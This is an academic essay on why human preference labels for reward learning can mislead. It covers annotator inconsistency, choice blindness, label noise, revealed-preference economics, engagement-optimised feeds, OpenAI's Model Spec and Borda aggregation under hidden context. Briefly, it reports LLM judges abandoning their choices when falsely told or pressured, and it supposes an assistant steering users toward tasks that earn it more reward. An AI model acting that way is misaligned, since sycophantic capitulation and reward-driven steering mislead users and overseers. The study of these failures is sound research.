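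Ghafouri and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity to search for pairs of near-duplicates that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies also came from the same model. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues think one prompt is more harmful than the other, and these four account for about two-thirds of the 240. The prompts in each of the other three pairs make the same request in different words. For these pairs, 29% of the observations differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

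Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of pairs that they matched on prompts alone. PRISM participants rated up to four replies to each opening prompt, so much of this apparent inconsistency probably comes from people liking one reply more than another.

The researchers then sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases, with the same prompt, reply and model, into four types.

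| Type | Example | Cases | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | The reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Repeat the item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: depends on what stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Change the wording but not the meaning | Improve the question |
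| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | A reply that just repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Include obvious failures, vary the order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Look for moderate differences on questions of value | Use it for training |

The categories are useful, but the counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. All 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges therefore became non-attitudes, as did seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or creative tasks did. Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about judgements on values, which are little affected by people who can't decide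 how much they like a greeting. The sample also contained only inconsistent cases, so we can't use it to estimate how common any of the types are.

Their most striking claim is that excluding the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. In an appendix, however, counting only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and counting only the less consistent half changed it on another 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

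The measure of consistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't involve rating anything twice. For each annotator and each theme, such as harm to children, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same annotator's ratings on random prompts}}.$$

Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. The measure therefore counts an annotator as inconsistent for giving 5 to a harmless question about child safety and 95 to a dangerous one, but as consistent for giving 90 to everything involving children. The "consistent" half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, but their consistency isn't a reason to trust them more, because the measure penalises people for drawing distinctions.

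### Swapping the chosen answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice that a choice has been swapped for the rejected option. In the original psychology experiments, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Most didn't notice. Wu had 50 people each judge 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of each person's pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

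Wu takes this as a challenge to the assumption that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states. But the software recorded each choice before swapping the answers, so the swap couldn't affect the label. Someone can choose for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, even though they didn't report the swap. Only 42 explanations clearly described the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to match either. Testing whether the labels were arbitrary would require showing people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work.

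The experiment does count against using written reasons to check labels, because people can write a plausible defence of a choice they didn't make. Language models acting as judges can do the same. Wu told 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 52% of the time when only its choice was. When Wu described the other answer as much better and asked the models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

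### Asking people to choose again

Two studies did ask people the same pairwise questions more than once. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled each time. They analyzed answers from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

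Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer an average of 6–20% of the time. At 20%, two answers picked at random from the same person would differ up to 32% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people similarly failed to repeat 32% of their choices after three days. The rate was 26% for choices first marked "much better" and 41% for those marked "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be chance.

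Keswani and colleagues found that people were less consistent on questions that were difficult for them. They counted a question as difficult for a person if a model fitted to that person's other answers gave the two patients similar scores. They argue that the inconsistency is therefore more than random noise. But Bradley–Terry also predicts less consistent answers when two options are close in value.

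### Inconsistency as a sign of weak preference

Defenders of standard reward models can build on that prediction. Bradley–Terry is a random-utility model, so it treats a person's changes of answer as a sign of weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this reading is often right for constructed preferences. Developers can also use richer models in which some annotators or questions are noisier than others.

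This defence works well when people's mistakes are independent of each other and of what is being judged. Wu tested this kind of noise by randomly flipping a share of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset and training reward models on them. The table shows how much accuracy a model with 86 million parameters lost on unflipped test comparisons.

| Share of labels flipped | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
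|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels, or about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Some arithmetic helps to explain why accuracy and gaps behave so differently. If a share $s$ of labels is flipped at random, a true win rate of $p$ becomes $s+(1-2s)p$. With 20% flipped, an ideal Bradley–Terry fit would change as follows:

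| True win rate | Fitted gap | Win rate after flips | Fitted gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The better answer still ranks higher in every pair, so an accuracy test barely detects the problem. But the largest gap falls from about 11 times the smallest to less than 6 times, which makes strong preferences look too much like weak ones. A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the calculation. If annotators slip more often on long medical answers than on jokes, the developer needs a separate rate for each, and one label per pair isn't enough to estimate them.

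Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less this selection improved the answers, and with 50% flipped it was no better than picking at random. The damaged models' own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

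In another test, Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu sees this as a danger because people are least sure about close pairs. However, the experiment reversed every label in the group, while annotators who were guessing would reverse about half.

### Effects of order, wording and display

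Averaging doesn't remove a bias that many people share. Wu describes a study in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Bradley–Terry would estimate the rightmost pair's utility as about 1.4 higher than the leftmost's, although they are worth the same. Collecting more choices would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

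Position bias is easy to handle because developers can shuffle the order of the answers. Each answer then appears in the favored position half the time, and the bias becomes noise that averaging can reduce.

Wording is harder to deal with. In two of the PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent, 22% and 24% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Its versions had average ratings of 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled out. The other asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and its averages were 80 and 65. A developer who used the first version would conclude that people object to the request more strongly than one who used the second. Some annotators may have had a reason to rate the versions differently, since the second mentions maximising power output, which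 sounds more like a legitimate goal.

Developers could average over several wordings, ways of displaying the options, and questions, but the result would depend on which ones they included. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted people's choices by showing them different numbers about the same clips. Asking a thousand more students about Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets would give very precise rankings from choices and from prices, but the two rankings would still differ. Somebody has to decide which way of asking comes closer to what people care about, because a noise model fitted to the answers can't determine that.

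### Checking for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items after the first showing and preferably in another session. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add \$250 to a \$5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank annotators, because a person who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. Pooling the repeats from all annotators would give a much better estimate of consistency for the whole dataset.

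*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check an annotator's consistency without repeating any comparisons. If an annotator prefers sentence A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those choices is inconsistent with the others. The annotator may have judged two of the pairs by grammar and the third by how well the text flows, in which case the instructions need fixing.

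An annotator can pass these checks and still be wrong. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. But different people's ratings of similarity in meaning agreed only weakly, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Likewise, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may give the same answers every time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, which retests can't show.

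Removing inconsistent annotators can also remove careful ones. In the kidney study, people who weighed more of the facts about each patient were less consistent. People who took longer to decide were also less consistent, though to a lesser extent. Filtering for consistency would favour people who follow one simple rule, such as always choosing the patient with more years of life to gain.

Sometimes people contradict an earlier answer because they have thought about it more. When the interviewer asked for their reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani et al., 2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Many participants in the study also came to rely more on the fact they considered most important as the sessions went on. A developer couldn't tell from their choices alone whether they had worked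 out what they believed or had grown tired. The later answers are the ones to use in the first case, and the earlier ones are better in the second.

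## Choice and welfare in economics

Annotators who pass every consistency check may still choose things that do them no good. Economists have argued about this gap between choice and welfare since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy. Reward learning similarly relies on people's choices between chatbot answers, and many of the objections to Samuelson's programme apply to it.

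### What consistent choices establish

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by assuming that shoppers maximised their utility, which nobody could observe. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson replaced utility with a rule about behaviour. Under this rule, someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded a second never buys the second when they could afford the first. Economists say that such a shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket, and they call the approach revealed preference theory.

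Suppose coffee costs \$1 and tea \$2, and a shopper buys one coffee and three teas for \$7. Three coffees and one tea would have cost only \$5. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys three coffees and one tea for \$7, although last week's basket would now cost \$5. The shopper has chosen each basket over the other when both were affordable, so no fixed ranking of baskets can explain the purchases.

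Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of baskets, the shopper could have been maximising some utility function. A higher value of that function need not be better for the shopper, since somebody who buys only what a domineering spouse likes can be consistent. The function is also only ordinal. Neither limitation matters for predicting how demand responds to prices, which was a large part of what economists wanted from the theory.

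A reward model that predicts new comparisons accurately has passed a similar test, with the same limits.

### Duty, commitment and the menu

Amartya Sen objected that people often choose for reasons other than their own benefit. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each serve two years if both keep quiet and ten if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves twenty. Each serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose both want to get out as soon as possible but keep quiet because they follow a rule against betraying a partner. An observer who infers preferences from choices would wrongly conclude that each would rather serve two years than go free.

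*Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two ways of caring about others. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also benefits you. With commitment, you help even though you expect to be worse off than if you hadn't. Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first lets the second choose, then complains when the second takes the large one. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he then has nothing to complain about. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, although he would have enjoyed the large one more.

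Annotators act out of duty when they follow a rulebook. An annotator who finds an accurate answer dull may still choose it because the instructions require accuracy. That choice is weak evidence of the annotator's own utility, but it may be a better guide to what users need.

Sen later added in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that the options on offer can change what a choice means. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. The same can happen when people compare chatbot answers. An answer about a medicine may look complete until the answer next to it mentions a side effect that the first leaves out. How people judge the first answer then depends on the answer shown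 beside it, and a reward model that gives each answer one score can't represent this.

### One choice, many explanations

Choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet, because he didn't know she was alive. We can infer what he wanted from his choice only if we know what he believed, and vice versa.

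An observer must also assume something about how people turn their beliefs and desires into choices. The Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly the same probabilities if we reverse the sign of every utility and also the sign of the choice precision:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u_A-u_B)\big)=\sigma\big((-\beta)\,[(-u_A)-(-u_B)]\big).$$

So the same comparisons fit both a person who usually picks the better answer and a person with opposite tastes who usually picks the worse one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out explanations like the second.

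People don't systematically choose what they like least, but it is hard to tell which of their choices are mistakes. More choices of the same kind won't settle this without some assumption about how people err. Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. This is a reasonable starting point, though people can also think for a long time and talk themselves into a bad decision.

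### Choices that people regret

Suppose a nurse opens a video app at ten every evening, intending to stop at eleven, but watches until one and regrets it the next morning. Her choices are consistent, since she could stop after any video and doesn't. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to connect choices like hers with welfare.

John Harsanyi answered this in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) by separating the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This explains why a man who drinks poison thinking it is wine hasn't got what he wanted, and the explanation rests on his own wants rather than someone else's idea of what is good for him. Hindsight feedback in the simulated shop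 works on the same principle, because it gives customers facts they lacked when they bought the television.

The nurse has all the facts, including that she will be tired, so only the requirement about her state of mind can make a difference. Somebody then has to decide that she thinks more clearly at nine in the morning than at midnight. Her idealised self may also want things that don't suit the real nurse, who might benefit a great deal from an app that locks her phone at eleven, even though a perfectly calm and rational version of her would have no use for it.

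Preferences can also change for reasons other than learning. If months of watching short videos leave the nurse unable to enjoy novels, neither her old tastes nor her new ones are based on a mistake. Tan and colleagues argue that informed preferences give no guidance in cases like this, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman denies that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, but he accepts preferences as evidence of welfare when people choose for their own benefit and are good judges of it. Sen's prisoners fail the first condition, and the misled television buyers fail the second. The nurse can probably judge which of two videos is funnier, but late at night she is a poor judge of whether to watch another. A developer could therefore learn from her choices between videos and ignore how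 many she watches.

Hausman argues that we can check whether people are good judges of their own welfare without a complete theory of welfare, because everyday knowledge is enough. We know, for example, that nurses need sleep. He is responding to the worry that such a check is circular, since it requires knowing what is good for people. Everyday knowledge helps much less when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage.

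In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep choice as the standard but draw fewer conclusions from it. Option $x$ ranks above option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the time of day, the wording or the order of the options. They prove that this ranking never forms a cycle, even if the choices do. If in the morning the nurse would choose an eleven o'clock bedtime, but at night she would choose more videos, the two options stay unranked. If she picks funny videos over dull ones at every hour, the funny ones rank higher.

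Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that rest on a demonstrable misperception. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. The nurse sees her options clearly, so discarding her midnight choices would require a claim about self-control, which is much easier to dispute than a claim about misperception.

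Developers could apply the same idea by asking annotators about each pair in several ways and keeping only the answers that never change. This would often leave Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets unranked, which seems right, since people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. But a reward model needs a score for every output, and annotators make mistakes. If an annotator picks the wrong answer once in a hundred times, asking about each pair enough times would leave almost every pair unranked.

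A final defence of choice does not depend on a claim about welfare. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden argues that people have reason to want the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. The nurse may value two quiet hours after a hard shift more than she admits when the alarm goes off. Her regret is another opinion that may be wrong, and neither an economist nor an app developer has been given the authority to favour it over her earlier choice.

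This is a good argument against switching off her phone. It doesn't show that the videos are good for her, or justify choosing videos that are especially hard to stop watching. If she sets a lock at ten and tries to remove it at midnight, both decisions are hers, so the argument doesn't settle which one to respect. The argument is also weaker for most reward learning, because it relies on people's authority over their own lives, and annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's questions.

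### When a platform learns from the extra hours

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can make such a person worse off even if its only goal is her happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

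Their model divides a user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and whenever the item appeals to it, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise a forward-looking self decides whether to stay. For the nurse, let $\bar v$ be the average value of a video to her forward-looking self, and $W$ the value of what she would otherwise do in that time. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she still gets something out of watching more, and a probability $p$ that impulse carries her on regardless. On average,

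$$\text{videos watched}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{utility}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants to watch. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, each of which gives her no benefit and lowers her utility by $W$. If her expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows some results for $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$.

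| | $q$ | $p$ | Videos per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that stay worthwhile for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can barely distinguish the second and third rows, though one change doubled her utility and the other nearly eliminated it. If the platform keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, sessions lengthen until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

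Impulsive appeal often comes with quality, so it isn't always bad. Suppose that raising $p$ from 0 to 1 also steadily raises the value of each video by 0.4. The nurse's utility then peaks at 11 when $p$ is 0.5. Maximising session length would push $p$ up to about 0.93, where she watches about 24 videos and her utility is zero.

In this model, Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which is the same judgement that Harsanyi needs about states of mind. Sugden would reject it. But the model explains why an A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish a good product from a compulsive one, even with unlimited users. Return visits are more informative, because the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, but they show only that the user expects the visit to be worthwhile, not how worthwhile.

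### What Twitter users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens in practice by comparing what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, retweeting and lingering. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

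The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Same, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

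Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so by the standard of revealed preference users prefer it. In the survey, users also rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, and they preferred the most recent tweets only when the tweets were political. This finding is weaker than the common claim that engagement algorithms show people things they don't want, but it fits the idea that anger holds people's attention without their approving of it.

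Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the same 20 or so. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who think carefully about what they want may still want to see their opponents insulted. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply, and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

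The third timeline was an exploratory analysis, and about half of its candidate tweets came from the engagement algorithm. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. More importantly, the study measured what people say they want, which is not the same as welfare. Survey respondents do not have to read what they ask for, and someone may ask for serious journalism because they like to think of themselves as a person who reads it.

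### Norms in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues think that the search for a better measure of preference is mistaken if the aim is an AI system that satisfies preferences. They reject four ideas that they find throughout alignment research:

1. People roughly maximise a utility function.
2. Rational agents must maximise expected utility.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
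4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

Their first argument is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, such as honesty, health or beauty, and that a ranking leaves out those reasons. Without them, it is hard to predict what someone would want in a new situation. Two annotators may both prefer a blunt answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short, but they will disagree about a longer honest answer.

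Another argument is that some values have no common scale. Tan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better, yet not think them equally good. Adding \$100 a year to one option should settle an exact tie, but it probably won't settle this choice. If the person picks each option half the time, Bradley–Terry can't distinguish this case from a tie, since it gives both options the same score and would count the extra \$100 as decisive.

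They also worry about adding up an assistant's rewards over many different tasks. If a chatbot's expected reward is 5 for helping with recipes and 3 for helping with taxes, steering its user towards recipes increases its total reward. Most current training scores one answer at a time, which limits this incentive, but it would matter if developers trained an assistant to maximise its total reward over months with the same user.

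Tan and colleagues would let developers keep using comparisons. They accept that a single reward is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose replacing preferences with the standards of a role. In their sketch, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the user decide without pretending to know the best option. It gives a person's values priority over their passing requests but doesn't manipulate those values, and it refuses to harm others. They want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards, so the standards for a self-driving car would differ from those for a chatbot.

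They argue that RLHF already works this way to some extent. When a developer asks annotators which answer is more helpful or truthful, the annotators judge how well each answer meets a standard, as a judge at a dog show does, and not which answer would make their own lives better. If that is right, it removes one objection to pairwise comparisons, because it no longer matters whether the annotator benefits from the chosen answer. But it also means we can't read the reward as anyone's utility, and a score for meeting a standard doesn't show how much meeting it is worth.

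People may not agree on the standards. Tan and colleagues reply that agreeing on rules of conduct is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. They add that people who disagree can each use their own standards where a system affects few outsiders, and that developers could rely on what people would hypothetically agree to where actual negotiation is too slow. The first two replies seem right judging by everyday experience, since people with very different ideas of a good life follow the same traffic laws. The third brings back Harsanyi's problem, because somebody has to work out what people would accept under conditions that don't exist.

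A defender of preferences can also point out that standards conflict. If kindness favours one answer and honesty another, the system needs some way of weighing them. Training it on human judgements of good assistance would bring back the earlier problems, because annotators would still judge inconsistently and with incomplete information, and their choices would still not show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Role norms change what annotators judge, but they don't make the judgements more reliable. The main advantage of role norms is that people can read and argue about them, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model.

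### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now combines several of these ideas. The version of 29 October 2026 treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values in situations that instructions don't address.

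*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which the Spec warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should also consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. This is close to Harsanyi's account of true preferences. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email.

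But the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise its concerns and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This gives informed preferences a role in advice while leaving the decision to the user, as Sugden would want. The compromise is sensible for the angry email, because reading a short warning takes little of the user's time and the user can still send it.

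The nurse is a harder case. Suppose she tells her assistant at ten to lock the video app at eleven, and at midnight tells it to remove the lock. Both instructions come from her, so treating instructions as the clearest signal doesn't settle which one better reflects what she values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

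## A college-advice chatbot whose users differ in income

When a developer fits a single reward model to comparisons from people who disagree with each other, the fitted reward settles their disagreement by a rule the developer may never have considered. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developer asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

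The example comes without utilities, so suppose that including the aid information costs 80% of users 1 unit each and gives the other 20% a gain of 20. Its average value is

$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 20=+3.2.$$

If users always pick the answer that is better for them, the version with the aid information wins 20% of comparisons against the version without it. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the version with the aid information a reward of $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39, relative to the other. The sign is wrong, and more data won't correct it. If the starting model gives both versions equally often, a policy trained with a KL weight of 1 includes the aid information 20% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.1 includes it about once in a million answers.

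### Hidden context

Income causes trouble here because it affects users' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything of this kind hidden context. It can be who the annotator is, something the annotator knows and the system doesn't, such as the date, or which of several instructions the annotator was following. Random slips also count. If $z$ stands for the hidden context and $u(a,z)$ for the utility of option $a$ in that context, the win rate in the data is

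$$P(a\succ b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counted as half a win. The reward model has to give each option one score, whatever $z$ was.

Income is hidden context only when the input doesn't reveal it. If a student writes that her parents can't afford tuition, the reward model can learn to score aid information highly after prompts like hers. The students most at risk are those who never mention money, perhaps because they don't know that aid exists.

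### Why the fit ranks options by Borda score

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons between randomly paired answers to one prompt, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The total loss is

$$L(r)=-\sum_{a\neq c}P(a\succ c)\,\ln\sigma(r_a-r_c).$$

If we raise the score of answer $a$ slightly, each rival $c$ changes the loss at a rate of $\sigma(r_a-r_c)-P(a\succ c)$, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum these rates must add up to zero, so

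$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The right-hand side divided by the number of rivals is the Borda score of $a$, which is its average win rate. The fit therefore matches every answer's average win rate exactly, even where it gets win rates against individual rivals wrong.

Adding $\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into $f(r_a)$, where $f(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r_c)$ is the same function for every answer and always increases with $t$. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

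Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to reward learning with hidden context. Their version adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution and leaves the ranking unchanged.

One of their proofs uses an example with three options, which we can read as three answers to the same question:

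| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2 for everyone |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Win rates | 60% against B, 60% against C | 40% against A, 90% against C | 40% against A, 10% against B |
| Borda score | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Answer A has by far the highest average utility, and a majority of users prefer it to each of the others. But B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often. The fitted scores predict that A beats B only 46% of the time, but it actually does so 60% of the time. So Borda scores can rank answers differently from average utility even when the majority preference in every pair matches the ranking by average utility.

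### Why strong preferences count for too little

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda score is an average of its positions in users' own rankings:

$$\text{Borda}(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],\qquad \text{average utility}(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big].$$

$F_z$ converts a utility into the share of options that the user likes less. A student who ranks the aid information first contributes the same amount to its Borda score whether it is worth 20 units to her or 2,000. If a user's utilities follow a bell curve, raising an answer's utility from average to one standard deviation above average raises it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Another standard deviation raises it only to the 98th.

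One advantage of ranking answers by Borda score is that it doesn't cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda scores also favour compromise answers that no group strongly objects to, although critics complain that the rule rewards blandness. But the ranking gives a student who can't pay for college no more weight than someone with strong feelings about fonts.

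Noise in people's choices can help. Suppose users make mistakes as Bradley–Terry assumes, with a choice precision of 1. Well-off users then pick the aid version by mistake 27% of the time, low-income users almost always pick it, and it wins 42% of comparisons overall. Its reward rises but is still negative, at −0.34. With a precision of 0.1, it wins 56% and its reward is positive, though developers are unlikely to want annotators who make that many mistakes. When choices are this close to random, the win rate changes almost in proportion to the utility difference, so large gains count for nearly their full value.

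### When the ranking matches average utility

Each user's utility for an option is the average over all users plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility if the deviations for all options are independent draws from the same distribution. The proof also needs a mild condition that rules out gaps around zero in the differences between deviations. The result holds because, under these conditions, an option A with a higher average than B beats any third option at least as often as B does, and beats B more than half the time.

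Random lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition when the answers are equally easy to read, but differences in income don't. The deviations for the aid version are −4.2 for 80% of users and +16.8 for the other 20%, while the version without it has none. The deviations for different answers probably aren't independent either, since a student who benefits from reading about the Pell Grant is likely to benefit from advice on campus jobs too.

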